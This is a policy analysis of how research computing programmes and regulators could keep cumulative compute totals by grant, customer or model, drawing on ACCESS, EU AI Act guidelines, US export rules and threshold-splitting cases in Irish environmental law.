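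Unlimited supplements matter less here than they would in a small class, because the panel has examined each project and will examine it again when it renews, usually after a year. A supplement request must also meet the same review criteria. When demand is high, ACCESS may decline the request or hold it for the next panel, which suggests that at quieter times a supplement can be approved without panel review. A project could then use far more in a year than the panel recommended, and the panel would learn of it from the next progress report.

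### The funder's review

Defenders of the reset can reply that experts have already reviewed each of the three grants. ACCESS relies on such reviews and does not assess the science again when a merit-reviewed grant supports a project. Deems tells applicants to describe their computing plan and not to argue for research that already has funding. If a project has no such grant, ACCESS reviews its intellectual merit itself, with scrutiny proportional to the size of the request.

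There is a good reason to avoid a second review. DiRAC, the UK's computing service for theoretical physics and cosmology, judges scientific merit separately from the case for the computing, which *FAIR-Compute* calls "double jeopardy". DiRAC assesses about 67 applications in each round, and operators of British facilities told the study's interviewers that an allocation review can take 60 to 100 person-hours. A team with three grants has arguably had more scrutiny of whether its research is worth doing than a team with one grant and one ACCESS panel review.

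Discover requests do get some review. The centres that run the machines check whether the work is suitable, and they can reduce or refuse each exchange of credits for machine time. ACCESS's criteria for all requests include whether the amount of computing is in proportion to the supporting grant. But these checks are quick. Deems reports that in 2024 the median project request took 0.65 days to decide, and that ACCESS approved 91% of projects. Reviewers also compare each request only with its own grant, so three requests can each be in proportion while nobody considers the total.

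The funder's review does not address most questions about computing. NSF judges proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts, two criteria that the National Science Board (2026), which oversees the agency, has found appropriate. Among other things, NSF asks reviewers whether the lead researcher has adequate resources. That question can reveal a shortage of computing, but it is not designed to detect excessive use. A reviewer may well comment on an extravagant computing plan, but the two criteria do not require anyone to estimate the GPU-hours or add up the team's use under previous grants. The three grants may also come from three different funders, because ACCESS accepts support from any source.

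ACCESS's panel asks much more about the computing. According to ACCESS's guidance for the largest requests, reviewers check that applicants have calculated the total correctly and justified the number and length of their runs. They can reject a proposal that has no data on the code's performance or doesn't describe the team's access to other computers. They also rate the project's prior usage, if any. A team that stays in Discover through three grants never has to answer these questions, so a badly inefficient program could run for nine years before an expert asked for its performance data.

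NSF's review has also become lighter, which weakens the reply a little. *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), an NSF staff memo of 1 December, cut the minimum number of reviews for a full proposal from three to two. In rare cases an NSF employee can write one of the two. It also announced that programme officers would be able to recommend an award without a panel discussion if the individual reviews supported it well enough. The agency had lost staff and was dealing with a backlog after a 43-day government shutdown. Many proposals will still get more than the minimum, but ACCESS does not distinguish between a grant that passed a full panel and one that passed on two reviews.

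Who has already reviewed the science matters little for security vetting, because neither NSF's two criteria nor the ACCESS panel's list includes a check for misuse. A project that went to the panel at 1.5 million credits would have its methods and efficiency examined more closely than a project that reached 4.5 million through three grants, but not its possible harms. ACCESS does recheck users' affiliations with each request, but a programme that wanted its limit to serve security would have to add a different kind of review at the threshold and carry the total over from one grant to the next.

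## The case for counting by customer

A total kept for each grant starts again with every new grant. Some researchers who study how governments could oversee AI through its hardware would instead keep one total for each customer, meaning whoever uses the machines, however many projects or accounts that customer holds. The unit of account (the person, project or organisation that a total covers) would then be the customer instead of the grant. The researcher with three overlapping grants in the earlier ACCESS example would have one total of 4.5 million credits instead of three of 1.5 million.

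These researchers write mainly about commercial cloud companies and the few customers who can afford to train the most capable AI models, and they are motivated by security rather than fairness. The arithmetic they propose would also work on a public supercomputer, but identifying the customer is much harder when the user works at a university.

### Compute accounting

Governments that want to know who is training large models depend heavily on what AI developers report about themselves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers, the companies that supply the computing, should keep records and check customers' activities, much as banks and airlines do. It would apply the same duties to a company's internal use when the company trains models in its own data centres.

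Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for working out how much computing a customer or a job has consumed. The basic inputs are the type of chip, the number of chips and how long the customer had them. A provider needs all three to send a bill, so it can do the accounting without installing anything new. Heim and colleagues expect that providers could also use basic technical data to distinguish training a large model from routinely running a finished one. Without access to the customer's code and data, however, a provider cannot yet verify details such as what kind of data the model was trained on.

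The total is useful even if the provider knows nothing about the individual jobs. Let j1, j2, … jn be the compute that a customer's jobs consume. No single job can be larger than the sum of them all:

largest job ≤ j1 + j2 + … + jn.

The customer's total is therefore an upper bound on the compute used in any single training run. If the total is below the scrutiny threshold, the provider can rule out that the customer did a training run above the threshold on its machines. If the total is above it, the customer may have trained one large model or run thousands of small jobs, and the provider has to find out which.

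The bound holds only for one provider's machines. A team can save a half-trained model and continue training it on another provider's machines, and neither provider's total would then cover the whole run.

### Chip-hours and early warnings

An earlier proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, relies on the same billing records. Cloud companies already charge by the chip-hour (one chip used for one hour) and can convert chip-hours into total arithmetic operations. The scheme would set its threshold in operations, and the government would review the figure periodically as training methods become more efficient.

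The provider would issue warnings as a customer's chip-hours reached set fractions of the threshold. In a research programme, such warnings would give reviewers time to prepare before a consumption-based trigger fired mid-award. If the flood-forecasting project described earlier had faced a threshold of 50,000 GPU-hours, with warnings at 50% and 80%, and had used its last award at a steady rate, the first warning would have come about a week after its upgrade in month 21 and the second in month 24. The second warning would have given reviewers about two months before the project reached the threshold. A cloud provider can also suspend access at any point, which a chip seller cannot do once the chip has left the country.

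A customer's total includes much more than the final training run. Teams also test different designs, repeat failed runs and tune settings, so the scheme allows for a total of two to four times the final run's compute. A team whose final run needs 20,000 GPU-hours may therefore use 40,000 to 80,000 in all. With a threshold of 50,000, that team could come under review even though its model is less than half the size the threshold was meant to catch. Raising the threshold to account for experiments would reduce these false alarms, but a team that copied a proven design and needed few experiments could then train a much larger model without review.

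### Provisioning audits

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out the steps of a regular "compute provisioning audit". The paper is written for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls on AI chips. BIS might one day let foreign cloud companies buy American chips on condition that they limit the amount of computing they supply to certain customers. The audit would check whether a company had kept to that limit.

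The cloud company first collects its billing records and the logs that show which chips it assigned to each customer. It then calculates each customer's compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic steps):

compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators.

An accelerator is a GPU or a similar chip. Peak speed is the number of operations it can perform per second under ideal conditions, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves.

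Suppose a customer uses 100 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs for 500 hours, or 50,000 GPU-hours. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, and 500 hours is 1.8 million seconds. With utilisation of 40%, the customer's compute is

10^15 × 0.4 × 1,800,000 × 100 = 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

This would have been large enough for the UK's Innovator route, but it is far below the main threshold in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about 1,400 times as much. Its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23 FLOP, which the same customer would reach after about 69,000 GPU-hours. A research programme that adopted the method would have to choose its own threshold, which for most subjects would have to be far below 10^26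 FLOP.

Utilisation is the least certain number in the formula. If the provider cannot measure it, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using a default value or estimating it from power consumption. A default of 40% would overstate compute by a factor of two for a customer who achieved only 20%. It would understate compute for a team that achieved more than 40%, so the result would not be a safe upper bound. A provider that wants an upper bound can set utilisation at 100%, which gives 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP in the example. The provider must also choose which peak speed to use, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

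A programme with one type of GPU could avoid these problems by counting in GPU-hours. Converting to FLOP is worth the trouble when someone has to add up usage across different chips or compare it with a legal threshold set in FLOP.

After the calculation, the provider adds up each customer's jobs for the period and checks the result against the total hours it billed. Twice a year it reports every customer's total to BIS or to an accredited auditor, although the US has no system for accrediting them yet. Because the audits are fairly intrusive, the proposal would limit them to customers in countries with a high risk of prohibited uses who use more than a set number of GPU-hours in a quarter.

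The proposal describes the total as cumulative, but each report covers only one period. A customer who used 40,000 GPU-hours in each of four half-years would have a running total of 160,000, but no report would show more than 40,000. BIS could easily add the reports together, since the provider links its records to a unique identifier for each customer. Unless it did, the count would start over each reporting period. The reports also arrive late. A customer who passed the limit in February might not appear in a report until the summer, whereas a chip-hour warning would have reached the provider before then.

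The main weakness that Avellar and Grunewald identify is that a customer can spread work over several providers at once. Three providers could each report 40,000 GPU-hours for a customer who had used 120,000. They suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud, and they rate the audits as "medium" in effectiveness because a sophisticated actor could still evade them. (The rating is their own judgement and does not come from a trial.)

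Public programmes have the same problem, since a researcher can hold NAIRR and ACCESS projects at once and also use a university cluster. They are probably better placed to solve it, because there are fewer of them, they do not compete for customers, and the same government often pays for them.

### What the US government has done

The United States has proposed or adopted several rules about remote computing, but none of them keeps a running total of each customer's use.

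In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained powerful AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. Companies would have had to identify every foreign customer, however little computing it bought, and report particular training runs, not the customer's total. The proposal would not have covered American universities. The reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, which Heim and colleagues saw as the start of record keeping by compute providers. They wanted to extend it to domestic customers who used computing on the scale of the most advanced models. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This removed the basis for the AI reporting duty but not for the identification duty, which rested on a 2021 order on cyberattacks.

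A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires buyers to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. It also caps total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the quantity that the seller ships to customers in the United States. This cap counts chips sold to a whole market and doesn't measure how much computing any one customer does with them.

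The newest rule comes closer to a limit on customers. Until November 2026, a company that could not legally buy an advanced American chip could often rent time on one in another country. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions.

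Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will supply a "significant" volume of computing to certain foreign customers. These customers have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives data centres that already supply such customers 90 days to obtain a licence, and exempts commercial recommender systems such as those used by online shops.

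"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP measures a chip's speed, based on how many operations it can perform per second and the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

This threshold limits how much capacity a customer can have at once. It does not appear to limit total use over time, as Morrison Foerster mention no period for counting it. Avellar and Grunewald draw the same distinction between compute, the work a customer has done over a period, and computational power, the capacity a customer has available at a given moment. A customer who rented 50 H100s continuously for ten years would use almost 4.4 million GPU-hours without coming near the threshold, while one who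 rented 800 for a single day would exceed it and use only 19,200.

A limit on capacity indirectly restricts the total, because 760 GPUs cannot supply more than about 6.7 million GPU-hours in a year. That may be enough for a government worried about the rapid training of very large models. But the limit would not restrict a research project that grows through small awards, because such a project may never use many GPUs at once.

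The rule does aggregate in other ways. It counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between connected sites. It also traces customers to their ultimate parent companies, which stops a Chinese company from escaping the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary. It is less clear whether each customer has a separate count, because the preamble refers in one place to supplying "companies" and in another to supplying "an entity". Two unrelated companies with 7 million TPP each would together exceed the threshold if all the covered customers of a data centre share one count, but neither would if each has its own. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of aggregation to be key issues.

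### The privacy objection

A customer's total can reveal what the customer is doing. If an AI company's use rises tenfold in a month, anyone who sees the figures can guess that it is training a new model. For academics, the worry is more that totals linking a person's projects across grants, machines and employers would create a history that no single application contains, and that a government might later use it for another purpose.

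*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* replies that the scheme does not require a privacy trade-off, because the provider already has the usage data. Heim and colleagues add that providers can use only high-level information, without looking at the customer's code or data. If regulators need more detail, further research might let customers use "confidential computing" to prove specific facts about a job without exposing the rest.

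This answer is convincing about collecting the data but less convincing about sharing it. A cloud company knowing a customer's total for billing is different from a government agency receiving many customers' totals twice a year. The remedy for customers who use several providers makes the problem worse, because competing companies would have to exchange information about their customers. Avellar and Grunewald rate their own audits as "relatively invasive", and Heim and colleagues call balancing confidentiality with reducing risk a critical challenge.

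The privacy objection is weaker for public research computing. Programmes already know who leads each project and how much it has used, and some, including INCITE, publish their awards with the lead researcher's name. A patient reader could already work out most of what adding up those figures would reveal. The loss of privacy would be greater if a programme also collected figures from university clusters and commercial clouds, which do not usually publish them.

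### Who is the customer at a university?

A cloud company's customer is normally whoever signs the contract and pays the bill. For academic work this is often the university, which may have thousands of unrelated users. If 200 research groups each used 10,000 GPU-hours in a year, their university's total would be 2 million. That is a correct upper bound on any one group's training run, but it is too high to be useful. With a review threshold of 50,000 GPU-hours, large universities would be under review constantly and small ones rarely, regardless of what their researchers were doing.

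Avellar and Grunewald describe another check, in which a provider compares a customer's use of computing with its line of business. Unusually heavy use by a biology laboratory, for example, might prompt questions. This check also fails for whole institutions, because a university covers almost every subject and so almost any amount of computing is consistent with its work. Totals by institution are better suited to planning. Heim and colleagues suggest that policymakers could use usage records to see how computing is distributed across a country, and give the NAIRR as an example.

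The lead researcher is a more useful unit, because the total would carry over through a renewal, a new grant or a move to another university. But if a professor leads a team's first project and a postdoctoral researcher in the same laboratory leads the next, the count starts again even though the work continues. The total can also be misleadingly high for a professor who formally leads several unrelated student projects.

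Counting by research group would deal with a change of leader, but a group has no legal existence and no fixed membership. People join for a year, belong to two groups or collaborate with a third, so the programme would have to define a group, and applicants would stand to gain or lose from how the definition was applied. The programme could combine projects that share most of their users, but a large collaboration could then connect many projects that have little in common.

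In this invented example, three projects contribute to the same AI model for chemistry. A professor leads one that has used 25,000 GPU-hours, a postdoctoral researcher in the professor's group leads one that has used 15,000, and a partner at another university leads one that has used 20,000, for a total of 60,000. The professor also leads an unrelated project that has used 12,000. Everyone else at the professor's university has used 2 million combined. The threshold is 50,000 GPU-hours.

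| Unit of account | Highest total connected with the professor's work | Review? | What the count gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 25,000 | No | Misses the other two projects on the model |
| Lead researcher | 37,000 | No | Misses the postdoctoral researcher and the partner; includes the unrelated project |
| Research group | 52,000 | Yes | Misses the partner; includes the unrelated project |
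| Institution | 2,052,000 | Yes | Misses the partner; includes everyone else at the university |

In this case, the group total triggers a review partly by luck. Without the unrelated project, the total would have been 40,000, and the group would have stayed below the threshold while contributing to a model that had passed it.

For most public programmes, counting by lead researcher is probably the best place to start. The programme already has the names, and the count would continue through ordinary renewals and new grants. If the application form also asked which earlier or current projects the work continues, the count could follow many projects through a change of leader, at least where applicants answer honestly. Security vetting gives a programme more reason to count by group, since any member may have access to what the group has trained. Both counts would still miss the partner at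 the other university, who would appear only in a total kept for the model itself.

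## The case for counting by model

In the chemistry example, only a total kept for the AI model would have come to exactly 60,000 GPU-hours. The argument for counting by model is that training adds up inside the model, wherever it takes place. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which a team can copy, publish or give to somebody else. Anyone who has the file can continue training where the last team stopped, with a new award or on another country's machines. A count by project or customer starts from zero at each handover, although the model keeps what it gained from the earlier training.

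Counting by model matters much more for security vetting than for merit review, because the compute an earlier owner used on a model is little evidence of whether the present team uses a machine well.

### The EU's cumulative total

The European Union counts compute by model in its AI Act of 2024. The Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter rules for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The Commission enforces these duties with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

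The Act leaves open much of what "cumulative" covers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but they set out the interpretation the Commission uses for enforcement. As a general rule, developers must count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes every computation that adjusts the weights, both in pre-training, the long first stage, and in later fine-tuning. It also includes the compute used to generate training data that isn't public, even data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. A developer that starts from existing weights or merges several models also counts the compute that went into those weights or models.

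Developers can leave out safety tests and other evaluations, exploratory research, and the compute used to generate public data. They can also leave out the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate (distillation). The resulting total is usually much smaller than a customer's, which includes all the experiments.

Counting by model gives the original developer a running total of compute. The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and including everything the developer later does to the model, before or after release. A developer that expects to stay below 10^25 FLOP must keep monitoring its compute use throughout that lifecycle. The count restarts only when the developer pre-trains a new model.

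### When somebody else modifies the model

A simple running total would work badly for everyone else. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that pre-training Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta has published that model, so a student could download it and train it for an afternoon. The resulting model would be far above the EU's threshold, and under a strict count the student would owe the same duties as Meta.

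The Commission therefore uses a different rule for outsiders. Let O be the compute used to train the original model and M the compute used for the modification. The outsider becomes the "provider" of the modified model, the Act's term for whoever is responsible for it, if

M > O/3.

Sometimes the modifier neither knows O nor can estimate it. The limit for M is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. (The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or can turn text into images or video.)

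The reasoning is that a modification this large will probably change the model significantly, in ways the original developer could not have foreseen. The European Commission accepts that few modifications reach a third today. It also calls the figure an "indicative criterion", so it can still consider whether a smaller modification has significantly changed what the model can do. A new provider normally has to document only the modification, but takes on the full systemic-risk duties if the original model already had them.

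The guidelines do not settle what happens when somebody modifies a model several times. Their section on modifiers refers to "the modification" in the singular and contains no rule for adding up successive modifications. The law firm Orrick notes the same gap in its briefing for companies, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), but advises modifiers to track all their changes because the Commission puts so much weight on a model's whole life cycle. If the Commission compares each modification with the limit separately, the one-third rule has the same weakness as request-based review.

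### Three small additions

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model then receives three additions of 1 × 10^24 FLOP each. Each addition is 12.5% of the original compute, and together they are 37.5%. The first brings the model's total to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the second brings it to exactly 10^25, which does not exceed the threshold. The third takes the total over the threshold, to 1.1 × 10^25.

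| Who makes the additions | Figures to compare | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP against 10^25 | The developer must notify the Commission |
| One outside company | 12.5% three times, or 37.5% together, against a third | The company becomes a provider only if the additions count together |
| Three outside companies in turn | 12.5% or less each time, against a third | None of them reaches the limit |

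For the single outside company, the result depends on the missing rule about whether its additions count together. If they do, the company becomes the provider, and its cumulative total should include the compute behind the weights it started from. That total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the systemic-risk duties would presumably apply. If each addition counts separately, nobody has to notify the Commission about the same model, since the original developer did none of the later work.

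An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), would have addressed this by requiring outsiders to add their own compute to the original model's if they knew that figure or should have known it. An outsider whose sum exceeded 10^25 FLOP would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk. The last of the three companies would have been responsible, as long as it knew the total for the version it received. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines has no such rule.

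Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, had supported that part of the draft because it stopped developers from avoiding the threshold by splitting the work between several companies. They would also require a short assessment of the new risks created by any modification, however small, since even light fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal. The Commission can still designate a model whose compute is below the threshold as having systemic risk, but it would first have to learn that the model exists.

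### The 15% proposal

American law has had the same difficulty. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered fine-tuning of at least 3 × 10^25 operations, but apparently only when the starting model was already above 10^26. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with 2 × 10^25 more without being covered by the bill.

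California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 total operations. The original training run counts toward that total, as does any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

Pistillo and Villalobos think that counting all fine-tuning goes too far, because fine-tuning is extremely common and usually takes very little compute. When they checked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, it listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". Several small rounds of fine-tuning would therefore count if they exceeded 15% together, a rule that the EU guidelines lack.

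In the example above, the first addition would not count, because 12.5% is below the limit. The next would bring the fine-tuning to 25%, and from then on all of it would count, so the model would pass 10^25 FLOP with the last addition. The proposal does not limit the sum to one developer's work, so the result could be the same whether one company or three made the additions.

The 15% figure comes from a calculation and not from a fine-tuning experiment. Pistillo and Villalobos took data from the Chinchilla paper (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), which measured how language models improve as developers train them with more compute. The measure is loss, the model's error in predicting text. In those data, loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, and it varies by about 1% by chance. An improvement therefore has to be about 2% before anyone can be confident that it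 is real. The increase in compute needed for that is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The 15% limit is a reasonable estimate of when more training of the same general kind makes a detectable difference. Fine-tuning on carefully chosen data can produce much larger gains with far less compute. Erben and colleagues cite a small language model whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that produced large gains with 1% or less. The limit may sensibly separate retraining from routine fine-tuning, but a model can still acquire a specialised ability well below it.

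### Counting everything a project spends

The definition of training compute matters as much as the percentage. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose that developers count all the compute they use in developing a model, including compute used for discarded versions and preparing data. They worry that developers will otherwise move work into exempt categories. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but that figure left out the training of R1, the more powerful model that V3 had partly learned from. Casper and colleagues would count the compute used to train such a parent model, whereas the European Commission's guidelines leave it out.

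They allow two exclusions. Developers can leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from the training data or teaching the model to refuse criminal requests. Developers would have to justify each case in an itemised report that an auditor could check, because many safety measures also make a model more useful.

The other exclusion is for open models and data that a developer obtains free from somebody else. Regulators often can't find out how much compute went into these, and everyone can use them. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could still count anything the same developer had released in, say, the previous six months, to stop developers from publishing a half-trained model and then treating it as a free resource. Companies that formally work together would count as a single developer.

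With this exclusion, the count no longer includes all of a model's compute after a change of owner. Suppose the outside company in the example had downloaded the original model free of charge. It would count only its own 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold, although the finished model had taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may want a separate rule for open models that are already above a threshold, but they leave its design to others. Models released below the threshold, like the one in the example, would need a rule too.

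### Estimating and checking the total

Developers can estimate a model's training compute from the hardware or from the model itself. The hardware method uses the formula from the provisioning audits described earlier. The other method suits most large language models and needs no records from the machine:

compute ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. One of the models in the European Commission's guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

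In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). A large difference between the estimates would be a reason to investigate. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together take less than 20% of the total. The Commission instead lets developers choose one method and allows an error of up to 30%.

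These margins are wide compared with small additions. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP is within the permitted error if the true figure is between 6.3 × 10^24 and 11.7 × 10^24. In the worked example, the permitted error on the final total is slightly larger than the three additions combined. A regulator who saw only the totals could not reliably tell whether the additions had been made, and would need a separate record of each one.

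Erben and colleagues suggest several ways to check what developers report. Regulators could look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, protect whistleblowers, and keep a register of large computing clusters. They could also ask cloud companies for usage data, but it is unclear whether the AI Act gives them the power to demand it, and the companies may object that the data is confidential. Erben and colleagues think thorough verification will probably require new laws or international agreements.

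### How research awards compare with the legal thresholds

The UK's largest recent award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, gives a sense of scale. Assume, as in the provisioning audit example, that the GPUs are similar to Nvidia's H100 and that utilisation is 40%. With the more exact peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second, a team that spent every hour training one model would use

1,400,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

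This is a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fiftieth of California's. The real figure would probably be lower, because no team spends all its time on a single successful run. The table converts the main legal thresholds into GPU-hours on the same assumptions.

| Threshold | FLOP | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| EU: modification of a model without systemic risk, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 23,000 |
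| EU: general-purpose model | 10^23 | 70,000 |
| EU: modification of a model with systemic risk, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.3 million |
| EU: systemic risk | 10^25 | 7 million |
| California: SB 53 | 10^26 | 70 million |

Almost all academic projects use far less compute than the thresholds meant for dangerous models, so a public programme that adopted 10^25 FLOP as its trigger would almost never review a project.

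However, the two lowest thresholds are within reach. One UK Gateway award and its supplement total 15,000 GPU-hours, or about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and two such awards provide 4.3 × 10^22. If a team used both to fine-tune an open model of unknown compute, each award would fall below the EU's limit, but the two together would exceed it. Whether successive modifications are counted together could matter to quite a small project.

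The consequences would be mild, since the team would mainly have to document its changes, and many projects would be exempt. The AI Act does not cover models used only for research before they reach the market, although uploading a model for public download can count as placing it on the market. The rules for general-purpose models also exclude models with a narrow purpose, whatever their size. The European Commission gives the example of a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and the flood-forecasting model described earlier would very likely be excluded too.

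### What a computing centre would need to know

To keep a total for each model, a computing centre would have to know which model each job trained, and whether the job changed the weights or only tested them. It would need to know which weights the team started from and how much compute had gone into them. It would also need to know about any training done on other machines before or afterwards.

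A centre's billing records normally show only the account, the hardware and the time. One account may cover the training of 20 models, and work on a single model may be spread over two accounts. The centre could try to track the model files, but teams copy, rename and merge them, and a weights file does not include a reliable record of the compute used to produce it.

Information about earlier training is often missing too. Some developers publish the GPU-hours they used, and the Commission calculated two of its eight examples from such figures. But Erben and colleagues found that, among the companies with the new "reasoning" models, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. Orrick points out that the original developer may not know what happened to its model later, because the AI Act does not require modifiers to report back. It advises developers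 to require this in their licences.

A public programme could do something similar in its award conditions. Teams that train or fine-tune large models would name the model they started from, give its previous total if they knew it, and report at the end how many GPU-hours they had added. If all three chemistry projects had named the same model, their programme could have added up the 60,000 GPU-hours without inspecting any files. The centre could also check that no team reported more GPU-hours than its account showed. It could not check training done elsewhere, and a team could hide a model's history by renaming the model.

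## Do thresholds fail when growth comes in small steps?

Keeping a running total takes effort, whether a programme counts by project, customer or model, and is worthwhile only if projects do pass review thresholds in small steps. The ceilings of current programmes would allow this, but no study seems to have measured how often it happens. There is better evidence from environmental law, public purchasing and medical research funding, where public bodies have also had to decide whether to keep a running total.

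### What the usage records show

*Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) analysed ten years of records for US academic machines, up to December 2023, from ACCESS and its predecessor XSEDE. It counted jobs, users and credits but not renewals, supplements or upgrades, so it offers only indirect evidence on whether thresholds fail when growth comes in small steps.

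The figures suggest a limit to how much computing could avoid expert review. In ACCESS's first 16 months, most of the computing on the main machines ran under Maximize and the equivalent XSEDE class, both of which require panel review. About 10% of lead researchers accounted for just under 80% of the total. Even if many small projects grew through repeated awards, a panel would still have examined the work behind most of the computing.

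This is more reassuring for merit review than for security vetting, because a share of computing that hardly matters to the programme can still be a lot for a single project. ACCESS's machines delivered about 2.6 billion credits' worth of batch computing in 2023. One per cent of that is 26 million credits, more than eight times the Accelerate limit.

Lead researchers have also begun to hold more allocations at once. XSEDE let each of them have one allocation of each type, and the average never exceeded 1.1 allocations per lead researcher. White and colleagues found that this average rose after ACCESS dropped the rule. In one 2024 round, 58 researchers submitted 91 Maximize proposals, according to ACCESS's *Announcements*. A panel reviewed all of these proposals, but they show that one project's total can be much less than a researcher's total.

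Some projects grow for reasons unrelated to avoiding review. The average GPU job used about three times as much compute at the end of the ten years as at the start, so a team could outgrow its class just by keeping up with its field. ACCESS also encourages teams to start small and upgrade, even if they know they will need Maximize. A high rate of upgrades would therefore be weak evidence of whether thresholds fail. The relevant projects are those that grow large without ever reaching the heavier review.

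### Ireland's forests and bogs

A 1985 European directive requires governments to assess a project's environmental effects before approving it, if those effects are likely to be significant. For many types of project, countries can set thresholds for which ones need an assessment. Ireland chose 50 hectares for peat extraction, 100 hectares for clearing land and, from 1996, 70 hectares for new forests. The European Commission took Ireland to court, and the European Court of Justice decided the case, Commission v Ireland, in *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999).

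The forestry rule already had a form of cumulative trigger, which counted a new forest together with any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. In the terms used for compute, this is a three-year trailing window with the applicant as the unit of account. The Commission objected that several developers could still plant an entire proposed conservation area without an assessment, as long as each stayed within 70 hectares over three years.

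Something similar had already happened in the Burren, a limestone region in the west of Ireland with rare plants and many ancient remains. A survey found 59 newly cleared sites covering 256 hectares. The average site was just over 4 hectares, far below the 100-hectare threshold, and none had needed an assessment. Ireland replied that 256 hectares was insignificant in an area of about 30,000.

A peat extraction project in Ireland is a closer match for a growing research project. It began at Clonfinane Bog in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, so it needed no assessment. By the time anyone asked about an assessment in 1996, it covered more than 50. At least 49 companies were producing peat in Ireland, and no peat project there had ever had an assessment.

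Ireland argued that the Commission had not proved that anybody had abused the thresholds, but the European Court of Justice ruled that the Commission did not have to prove this. The wording of the Irish rules let harmful projects escape assessment, and since the directive was meant to prevent damage, the Commission could act before any damage occurred. A government that "merely set a criterion of project size" also had to make sure that developers could not avoid the law by splitting projects.

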